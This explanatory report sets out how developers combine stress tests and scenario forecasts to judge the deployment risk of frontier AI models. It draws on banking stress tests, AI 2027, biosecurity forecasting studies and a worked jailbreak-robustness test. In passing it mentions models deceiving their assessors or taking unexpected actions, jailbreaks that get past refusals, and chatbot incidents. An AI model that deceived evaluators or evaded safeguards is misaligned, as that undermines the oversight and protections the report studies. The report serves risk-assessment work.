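# Stress tests and scenario forecasts in judging the deployment risk of frontier AI

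## What do stress tests and scenario forecasts each tell a developer before release?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable of its time. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write software and, given the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. The category has no agreed boundary. California Assembly staff, analysing a 2025 bill, described frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. The European Union uses a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), that threshold captured every frontier model as of July 2025.

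Before releasing a frontier AI model, a developer must judge its deployment risk, which is how likely the model is to cause harm once people use it and how severe that harm would be. Stress tests and scenario forecasts can both inform this judgement. A stress test measures how the model's safety or performance degrades as testers change stated conditions. A scenario forecast describes a course of events that leads to harm and estimates how likely those events are.

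### The release decision

The developer can release the model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. The restrictions are usually safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or severity of harm. For example, a developer might train the model to refuse certain requests, screen its inputs and outputs with a classifier (a separate program that flags dangerous content), or reserve some abilities for approved customers.

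*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes the usual stages of assessment before release. Before training, staff identify the planned runs that could produce a large jump in ability. During training, they run quick benchmarks to look for signs of one. Once the model is ready, the least demanding check compares it with an older model that the developer already considers safe enough, which takes days. If the result is inconclusive, testers check for "bottleneck" skills, which experts think stand between an attacker and serious harm, such as laboratory technique for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. This can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. The most demanding check simulates a long stretch of an attack from end to end, using harmless stand-ins, and compares people with and without access to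 the model. If the first results look reassuring, the developer may give trusted partners limited early access during the later checks.

Under the EU's code of practice, developers similarly carry out lighter evaluations throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment immediately before it goes on the market, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that developers should assess risk before deployment and 94% that they should also do so before training.

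A model can do harm before its public release, because developers commonly use it internally first, for instance for their own programming and research. The Frontier Model Forum report separates risks by whether they depend on release. Misuse by people with few resources mostly becomes a serious concern when a model is widely available, so a developer can deal with it closer to launch. A model that takes unexpected actions, deceives the people assessing it, or is stolen by sophisticated thieves could cause damage without being released. California's 2025 statute, whose text appears in ETO AGORA's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines catastrophic risk to cover a frontier model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. Developers there must assess the risk from internal use and publish a transparency report before deploying a model, according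 to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### What a stress test measures

Suppose the owner of a garden shed wants to know whether its roof will survive the winter. She could run a stress test by building several identical sheds, piling sandbags on the roofs a few at a time, and recording how many roofs collapse at each weight. The same vocabulary applies directly to AI.

The stressor is the condition that the tester changes, such as the weight of the sandbags in a load test. For a language model, it might be the number of attempts. Testers put the same forbidden request in one wording, then ten, then a hundred, and record how often at least one attempt gets a harmful answer. The response curve plots this failure rate against the level of the stressor. Sensitivity is the steepness of the curve, or how much the failure rate changes when the stressor changes. A cliff edge is a point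 where a small increase in the stressor causes a large rise in failure. If the model keeps refusing for up to 100 attempts but gives a harmful answer in most cases by 120, the developer has found a cliff edge.

The safety margin is the distance between the conditions the developer expects in use and those at which safety becomes unacceptable. If the developer expects few users to try more than 20 times, and failures become unacceptable at 100, the margin runs from 20 to 100. The margin means little unless the lower figure is right, and no test of the model can check that figure because it is a claim about users. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the EU code also calls for developers to consider gaps in their evaluations when they set the margin. That seems sensible, because a threshold measured at 100 attempts may really be 60 if the testers were not very skilled.

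### What a scenario forecast estimates

The shed owner also needs to know how much snow to expect. A weather service might tell her that a storm in which moist air runs into a cold front over the hills would leave half a metre of snow on her roof, and that the chance of one this winter is 5%. This is a scenario forecast, which describes how an event could happen and estimates its probability.

In an AI version, someone with basic scientific training might decide to make a pathogen, get past the model's safeguards, obtain the steps he was missing, acquire the materials and succeed in the laboratory. The forecaster then estimates how likely the whole chain is within, say, a year of release. The scenario and the estimate can come from separate exercises. Koessler and Schuett treat scenario analysis as a way to find risks by reasoning forward from the present. To estimate likelihoods, they turn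 to other techniques such as the Delphi method, a structured way to collect and combine expert judgements.

### How the two fit together

If every failure were equally bad, one line would relate the two methods:

**expected harm = Σ p(x) × f(x), summed over all conditions x**

A stress test estimates f(x), how often the model fails when condition x occurs, and a scenario forecast estimates p(x), how often that condition will occur in use.

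In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimated how often programs that sort inputs into categories would fail in real use. They divided the space of possible inputs into small cells, multiplied the estimated failure rate in each cell by the probability that a real input would land there, and added up the results. Their running example was a square of two-dimensional points, divided into 250 by 250 cells. Even there they needed strong assumptions. They treated their existing data as a random sample of real use, but conceded that this may not hold, since developers tend to collect training data in balanced proportions. They had to guess the right answer for cells that contained no data, and they cautiously set the failure rate to 100% for cells that straddled two categories. All these difficulties are worse for a frontier model, because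 its inputs are open-ended text, images and actions, and before release there is little or no record of how people will use that particular model.

Failures also differ in how much they matter. If the points in the square stand for traffic lights, Zhao and colleagues note, mistaking red for green is a safety problem, while the opposite mistake only hurts performance. The fuller formula therefore multiplies each term by s(x), the average severity of a failure under condition x:

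**expected harm = Σ p(x) × f(x) × s(x)**

A hypothetical example shows how much the failure rate depends on both how often attackers succeed and how common they are. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in one of every million ordinary conversations and in 20% of conversations with a determined attacker. If one conversation in 10,000 involves an attacker, attackers cause about 20 failures per million conversations, and everyone else causes about one. If only one in a million involves an attacker, attackers cause 0.2. The stress test result is the same in both cases, but the total failure rate differs by a factor of more than 17. A developer that knows attackers make up one conversation in 10,000, but not whether they succeed 20% of the time or 0.2%, can't tell whether they will cause 20 failures per million or 0.2. If a successful attack does a thousand times as much damage as an ordinary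 failure, then at the 20% success rate attackers account for nearly all of the expected harm when they make up one conversation in 10,000, and still for most of it when they make up one in a million.

So neither a high failure rate nor a high chance of attack is enough to establish a high risk. The Frontier Model Forum report makes a similar point about its simulated attacks. To estimate harm from a measured increase in people's abilities, an analyst also has to estimate how many potential attackers there are, how likely they are to pursue harmful goals, and how likely they are to succeed outside the test.

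Zhao and colleagues assume that their estimates of p and f are independent of each other. That is reasonable for a camera looking at traffic lights, because the lights aren't designed to fool it. But people who want a model to misbehave look for the conditions under which it fails most, and once a working trick circulates online, a rare condition can become common. If p rises where f is high, multiplying separate average estimates of the two will understate the risk. The release decision also changes p, because a model that only employees can reach has a different mix of users from one that anybody can reach.

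### Four exercises with similar names

People use "stress test" and "scenario" loosely, and at least four different exercises tend to run together. The examples in the table are invented.

| Exercise | What the developer does | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| One-factor sensitivity test | Raises the number of attempts and keeps everything else the same | f as one condition changes |
| Test of several changes at once | Raises the number of attempts, adds web access and lengthens the conversation | f under a combination of conditions |
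| Narrative scenario | Describes how thieves could steal the model and use it in an attack | A condition x to examine, with no p |
| Probabilistic forecast | Puts the chance of such a theft within a year at 2% | An estimate of p |

One-factor tests are easy to interpret because only one thing changes, but conditions in the world tend to change together. In *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk*, Cai, Haugh and Li (2026) studied this problem in investment portfolios. A conventional portfolio test shifts some market factors and often overlooks how the others depend on them. In their experiments, this could substantially understate risk, including for portfolios that looked safe under standard tests. A developer would make the equivalent mistake by testing an AI model with many attempts but no tools, then with tools but few attempts, and never with both tools and many attempts.

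*Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Federal Reserve staff give policymakers a handful of scenarios for how the economy could go wrong, without probabilities, and a statistical distribution of growth that doesn't explain what would cause each outcome. Neither gives the probability of a recession that starts in the financial system. In December 2007, just before the financial crisis deepened, the Board's staff presented seven alternative scenarios. Economists at the New York Fed, who were in daily contact with Wall Street, separately put the chance of shrinking output at roughly 15%, while a survey of professional forecasters showed little downside risk. When Adrian and colleagues later matched the scenarios to the probabilities, they found that the scenarios covered only part of the risk. The sum over x can understate an AI developer's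 risk in the same way, because a condition that nobody wrote down adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is.

They argue that the two tools complement each other and that central banks need both because they face deep uncertainty, where experts disagree about both the probabilities and the model that produces them. Developers of frontier models are probably in the same or a worse position, since they have no comparable history of crises to learn from.

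### Stress tests in banking

Financial supervisors build stress tests out of scenarios, so in finance the two are not opposed. Stress testing began in engineering, as Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) point out in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, but it became a standard regulatory tool in banking. Baudino, Goetschmann and colleagues (2018), in *Stress-testing banks*, trace its first uses there to the early 1990s, when individual banks ran tests for their own risk management. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank began testing whole banking systems in 1999, and US authorities used a test in 2009 to find out whether the largest banks had enough capital to get through the crisis. European nuclear regulators took the term from the banks in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, according to ASN's *Nuclear accidents and developments in nuclear safety and radiation protection*.

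Borio and colleagues break a stress test into four elements: the exposures under stress, the scenario that supplies the shocks, a model that translates shocks into losses, and a measure of the outcome. In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), the severe scenario has US unemployment rising to 10%, share prices falling by about 58% and house prices by 30%. Under those conditions, the 32 banks in the test would lose nearly $708 billion, and their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*. The Federal Reserve emphasizes that its scenarios are not forecasts. In the terms of the formula, it picks a harsh x and estimates what would happen there, without estimating p(x).

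Passing a stress test is evidence about the scenario tested and little else. In August 2008 the IMF reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient, and the country's three largest banks collapsed that October. One partial remedy is the reverse stress test, which starts from a failure and works backwards to the conditions that would cause it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends it for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), on the grounds that analysts generally cannot list the dangerous scenarios for them in advance. A reverse stress test can identify a scenario missing from the list, but it doesn't estimate how likely that scenario is.

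Some AI researchers now use "scenario" and "stress test" together, as banks do. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026), a paper on programs that predict quantities such as electricity demand, argues for testing them under named events, such as a surge in demand during a heat wave, instead of random noise. A scenario in this sense is a detailed description of the stress applied in the test.

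### Forecasts of ability and forecasts of harm

Much AI forecasting concerns what models will be able to do and when. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, reviews predictions about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. It urges forecasters to focus less on predictive accuracy and more on preparing for a range of futures. That may be good advice for a government planning years ahead, but a developer with a finished model has a narrower problem. The developer can test most of the model's present abilities directly but lacks an estimate of the harm that this release, with these safeguards and these users, would cause.

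A correct forecast of a model's abilities can still leave the harm from its release very uncertain. If forecasters rightly predict that next year's models will find serious flaws in widely used software, the harm from releasing one of them still depends on who gets access, how many of those people intend to attack, how often the safeguards stop them, and whether defenders repair the flaws first. The developer can measure some of these factors at least roughly before release, but has to forecast the others. The Frontier Model Forum report finds no established consensus on how to turn the results of simulated attacks into a figure for real-world risk, even among the companies that run the simulations.

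## How are scenario forecasts of AI risk made, and how accurate have forecasts been?

A forecaster can turn a worry about an AI model into a number by writing out how the harm would happen, estimating how likely each step is, and multiplying the estimates. Suppose a developer fears that criminals will use its new model to shut down hospital computers for ransom. With invented figures, the path might look like this:

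| Part of the path | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Gangs that try to use the model for this in a year | 20 |
| Chance that a gang gets past the model's safeguards | 30% |
| Chance that it then enters a hospital network it couldn't have entered without the model | 20% |
| Chance that it then shuts the hospital's systems down before staff can stop it | 25% |

**20 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.3 extra shutdowns a year**

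If a shutdown does $50 million of damage on average, the expected harm is $15 million a year.

A stress test can supply the 30% figure, provided the testers are about as skilled as real gangs. Police and insurance records may help with the number of gangs. The forecaster probably has to ask experts for the other figures. Ideally, the experts answer separately, compare their reasons and then revise their answers.

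The word "then" in the last two rows means that each probability has to assume the earlier steps have already happened. Gangs that get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than the others, so a forecaster who used an average gang's success rate in the third row would get too low an answer. The path also leaves out other routes, such as a gang using the model to write convincing emails to hospital staff, which the forecaster would have to estimate separately and add to the total. Splitting a path into many steps can also make any harm look unlikely, since ten steps at 80% each multiply to only 11%.

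### How the errors grow

Suppose each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3. If all four are too low by that much, the true figure is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times the combined estimate, or about 24 shutdowns a year. If all four are too high by that much, it is about one every 270 years.

Independent errors would partly cancel. Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, and independent errors there combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Four equal errors therefore add up to twice the size of one (√4 = 2), which gives a factor of 9:

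**combined error = 3^√4 = 3² = 9**

The range is then one shutdown every 30 years to 2.7 a year. That is still wide, but a hospital regulator could use it.

Real forecasts probably fall between these two cases, because the same people usually make all the estimates, and someone who overrates AI will tend to do so at every step. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 on the log scale, the combined factor is about 32.

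Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors model estimated when AI would become powerful enough to transform the economy. A retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, describes how the model went wrong. Cotra's estimates of company spending and computing power per dollar were close. But she estimated that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they actually improved by 200%, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 65 over five years. A few smaller errors were in the same direction. Cotra had said she was least sure about algorithmic progress, but she still underestimated how far off her estimate could be.

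Forecasters often use Monte Carlo simulation to account for the uncertainty in each estimate. A program draws a random value for each step from its estimated range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. A few very high products usually pull the average above the median. Suppose a forecast multiplies four estimates, the forecaster is 90% sure that each is within a factor of 3, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on the log scale. The average result is then about 2.4 times the median, so a developer that reported the median as its expected harm would understate it by more than half.

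### Proposals for better risk models

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that most work on AI risk either describes scenarios without numbers or measures what a model can do without tracing how that would lead to harm. They point out that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate.

One proposal is for forecasters to attach every estimate to a step in a scenario and record how the steps depend on one another. Older industries already have tools for this. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from the first failure and follows the ways it could develop. A Bayesian network records how the probability of each event changes when others happen.

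Touzet and colleagues also compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with some fixed requirements that a system must meet however unlikely an accident is. For AI, they suggest that regulators could require developers to model their risks, have independent experts audit the models, and compare the results with a limit set in advance. Much would then depend on the multiplied figure, and a ninefold range in each direction can easily include values both above and below the limit. Developers also still have no agreed way to turn test results into a figure for real-world risk, so the regulator would be comparing its limit with an educated guess.

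The hospital forecaster at least knew what she was afraid of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, worry about catastrophes that nobody has thought of. They propose that one team should write detailed accounts of possible disasters and a separate group of insurance underwriters should estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The two groups would repeat the exercise, so that more disasters move from the unimagined to the imagined. In the simplest version of their model, the total loss is the sum of the losses from each event:

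**X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t)**

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the cost of one of them. If cost and frequency are independent, the expected loss is the expected number of catastrophes times their average cost.

Carpenter and colleagues find that it helps to keep scenario writers independent of the underwriters. This makes sense, because someone who has spent weeks making a disaster sound plausible is badly placed to decide that it is unlikely. Their precedent is a US terrorism-insurance programme. Insurers were given a scenario in which a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium across part of the city, and had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical claims. Insurers can therefore price a detailed event that has never happened, but they know which buildings and workers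 they cover, and they did not have to estimate how likely the bomb was. For AI, the probability may well be harder to estimate than the losses.

Writing more scenarios soon becomes unmanageable too. Convergence Analysis, a research group that favours using scenarios alongside forecasts, describes a study of competition law whose five variables, such as the speed of AI development and the number of developers, could combine in 486 ways. Another study had 14 variables and more than 15 million combinations. Its researchers asked experts to forecast each variable, then reduced the combinations to four scenarios by looking for clusters in the answers, so the quality of the scenarios depended on the quality of the forecasts.

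*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts from the method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. An engineer can estimate how often a power grid will fail by combining the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. A neural network can't be divided into parts with known failure rates, and a capable AI system may fail in ways nobody anticipated. In the adapted method, assessors instead go through a list of the system's abilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and trace how each could lead to harm. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and document their assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

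Broad bands avoid false precision. If each band covers a factor of ten, independent errors in the hospital example would put the forecaster's estimate about one band from the truth. If the errors all went in the same direction, her estimate could be nearly two bands off, and she would have to examine her assumptions closely to notice.

### Estimating the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting geopolitical events. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

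Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026, and under some further assumptions about safeguards. The median expert gave these answers:

| Assumption | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
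| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The last row combines several safeguards. Developers keep their models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) private and protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals). The law also requires companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. An epidemic counts only if it kills at least 100,000 people, so the estimates imply at least 300 expected deaths a year at 0.3% and at least 1,500 at 1.5%.

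In the median expert's opinion, safeguards therefore remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk in the influenza case. A developer can't claim all of that reduction for its own release, because lawmakers control the screening of DNA orders. The study also didn't test any safeguards. Participants had to assume that jailbreak protections were in place, and only a stress test can establish whether a particular model's protections work.

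The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is also hard to interpret, because if AI matches the best virologists by early 2026, it has probably advanced quickly in other ways too, and some of the rise may reflect those advances. Even so, conditional questions like these are more useful to a developer than a single overall probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends them because a decision maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening has little idea whether any action would change that chance.

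*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, converts the results of capability tests into expected deaths each year from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave median estimates similar to its author's, though everyone was highly uncertain. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it would be more so if the reviewers had made their estimates without reading his.

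### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

Nobody can check the estimates for 2028 yet, but the dates of other AI forecasts have passed. The best known are in AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over more of the research needed to build their successors. The systems become superintelligent in 2027, and in one of the two endings they kill everyone.

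The AI 2027 scenario was more specific than anything its authors were confident about. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says that a vague account is more likely to be true, but a specific one can be worth working through even if it is unlikely. The scenario's timing matched Kokotajlo's median estimate when the group began writing. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that his median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time they published.

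In February 2026, the group compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the individual results were:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had AI rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.
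- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months late.
- The length of coding task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace in the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph it had published, which contained an error.

The overall grade depends on how the scores are averaged. The group averaged by category and got between 58% and 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, and the group didn't want those to dominate. That's reasonable, although the group was choosing how to grade its own forecast.

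The blog Second Thoughts pointed to a much lower figure of 17% for how far AI had sped up research on AI software. A member of the group replied that it was so low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the initial speed-up. Either way, this weakness in the forecast matters because the scenario's rapid finish depends on AI speeding up AI research.

The group judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, and conceded that at least one had been easy. The prediction most relevant to deployment risk was that real-world use in 2025 would produce no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted, and users had prompted some of Grok's behaviour, so the group couldn't decide whether the incident counted. A forecast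 of harm needs a definition precise enough to settle such cases.

The authors' forecasts have changed a good deal since. By August 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was the end of 2029. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and to become superintelligent in 2034. By 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project had changed direction again, titling its latest update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

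In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi links this shift to a report on the pace of work inside Anthropic by METR, an organization that measures AI abilities. He puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks many forecasters should have reacted to the available evidence months earlier. Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but a developer that had scheduled its safeguards work around the January estimate would have lost several years of preparation by November.

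### Forecasts that were too slow, and one that was too fast

AI 2027 overestimated AI progress in 2025 on most measures, but most participants in the biological-risk study underestimated it. They thought that AI wouldn't match the best team of virologists until after 2030. The Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The assumption that raised the median expert's estimate to 1.5% was therefore already true when the results came out.

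Forecasts in broader surveys have been both too high and too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasters as overestimating progress, though it cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this. For instance, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. In 2026, forecasters seem to have underestimated progress instead. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that by early March, her January prediction for the length of software tasks AI could manage already looked clearly too conservative.

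Experts as a group have raised their expectations too. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of the Institute's standing panel, in which both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.

Making a virus takes more than scoring well on a virology test. The research group Active Site ran a randomized trial to see whether AI could help novices with laboratory work, and the Institute asked 77 people to predict the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports how accurate the predictions were. This exercise is the closest thing there is to a scored forecast of a step toward a biological attack.

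The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks and the materials for three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% (roughly five people) for the internet group and 5.2% (roughly four) for the AI group.

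Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists did worst, with 30% and 40%. The groups were small, so the ranking could be partly luck, but it suggests that knowing how to do laboratory work may not help much in predicting how well novices will do it.

Numbers as small as four and five can't rule out a worthwhile benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports the trial, pools results from several tasks and estimates that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The models tested are now more than a year old.

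The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by attack or laboratory accident, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After they learned that AI had helped novices in the trial far less than they expected, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change may be reasonable, because the trial covered only one step and most of the risk may depend on others, such as whether anybody tries to cause an outbreak. It could also mean that the forecasters were too stubborn. When they imagined a later trial in which AI raised novices' success fivefold, the median risk only about doubled, to 0.7%.

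The table collects the forecasts with a clear result.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches top virologists on a test | After 2030 (most participants) | By April 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Novices with AI who complete three laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Parry and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | AI Futures Project |
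| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | AI Futures Project |

All of these are forecasts of what AI can do, how much it helps people, or how much money it makes. Hardly anybody has scored a forecast of a rare harm from AI, and for the worst harms it may be impossible to do so in time. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. Each year without an epidemic would favour the first forecaster by only about 1.012 to 1, so it would take roughly 250 such years to favour her by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favour the second forecaster by 5 to 1, which still wouldn't settle who was right.

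### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore the most extreme of these estimates. Their Normal Tech essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, concerns the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They argue that a forecaster trying to convince a sceptic of such a probability can appeal to past cases, a theory, or personal judgement, and that none of these works for extinction.

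An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. There are no similar cases for extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that the industrial revolution or the extinction of other animals is similar enough. Theory can sometimes substitute for past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that destroyed a civilization, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts because they understand the physics. AI risk depends on future technology and on how people govern it, and there is no comparable theory of either.

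Forecasters must therefore rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. An AI expert near the top of the range and a superforecaster near the bottom differed by at least a factor of 100. Participants had months to persuade each other, with money at stake, but few changed their minds.

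A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either in judging their forecasts of AI risk, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They imagine two forecasters who give the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. That forecaster greatly overestimates the rarest events, but these make up a small part of her record, and each error barely worsens her score. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was the worse of the two.

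That figure depends on scoring all her forecasts together. If an evaluator looked only at the events she put at 1%, whose true probability averages 0.5% in this example, a few thousand of them would usually be enough to show that her forecasts were too high. The argument still holds for extinction, because nobody will ever have thousands of possible extinctions to check. It is weaker for smaller harms that are unlikely in any one case but happen somewhere fairly often, such as serious break-ins at particular companies.

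Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting, and some scoring rules penalize a forecaster far more for calling a disaster impossible than for exaggerating its chances. They mention in a footnote that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but set this aside because people who want governments to restrict AI rely on high estimates and so have to defend them.

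A reader commenting on the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why the policies shouldn't also have to help if it is high. Being very unsure can even increase the expected harm. Someone who finds a 1 in 10 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction equally believable has an average estimate of about 5%, which is alarming. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that this just averages two made-up numbers.

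I think the reply succeeds against anyone who treats an unreliable estimate as a reassuring one, but it doesn't show that the risk is high or justify any particular restriction. The remaining disagreement is about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who would limit other people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of a model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* instead recommends treating AI the way defence planners treat a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for even if they consider it unlikely.

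The essay objects to basing public policy on these probabilities but says that forecasts may help companies, so its objection applies less to a developer's own release decision. It also supports forecasts of milestones such as test scores and economic effects, because people can check them and learn whose predictions to trust. However, a test score can be easy to check and still reveal little about harm, as the laboratory trial with novices showed.

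Even a forecast with a near deadline is hard to check if the event is rare. Suppose a forecast gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model causes a mass-casualty attack within a year of release. The year will probably pass without an attack whether the true chance is one in a hundred or one in a million, so the forecast is almost as hard to score as one about extinction by 2100. Forecasts of the frequent steps on the way to an attack are easier to check. Before release, the developer can predict how many users will try to jailbreak the model in its first month, how many will succeed, and how long it will take for a working method to appear online, and it will know the answers within weeks. Deployment simulation, which replays past conversations through an unreleased model, produces forecasts of this kind for ordinary misbehaviour.

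A developer that kept such a record would learn whether its estimates for the early steps tend to be too high or too low, and by how much. In the hospital example, that could reduce the error in the number of gangs and in their chance of getting past the safeguards. If each error fell from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the combined error would fall from a factor of 9 to about 5, assuming the errors are independent. Most of the remaining error would come from the two later steps, where attacks are rarer and the developer may never find out what happened.

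## How is a frontier model stress-tested?

A tester checking an estimate like the hospital forecaster's 30% chance of getting past the safeguards starts with a claim that a test result could prove false. "The model refuses to help anyone break into a computer network, even late in a long conversation" is specific enough, whereas "the model is safe" is too vague for any single result to contradict. The first claim depends on the model's refusal training continuing to work as a conversation grows, so the natural stressor is the number of messages before the forbidden request. The tester picks levels that run from ordinary use to well beyond it and keeps everything else the same.

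Before she sees any results, she decides what counts as a failure. A model might refuse and then add a useful hint anyway, and it is tempting to excuse such answers once they appear. She also asks the developer what failure rate it would accept, say 0.5%. Then she runs 1,000 conversations at each level. With invented results, the response curve might look like this:

| Messages before the request | Failures in 1,000 | Measured failure rate | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
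|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 150 | 180 | 18% | 20% |

The curve is almost flat up to 100 messages, then rises sharply somewhere between 100 and 150. The tester could narrow down where the rise starts by trying 110 messages, 120 and so on.

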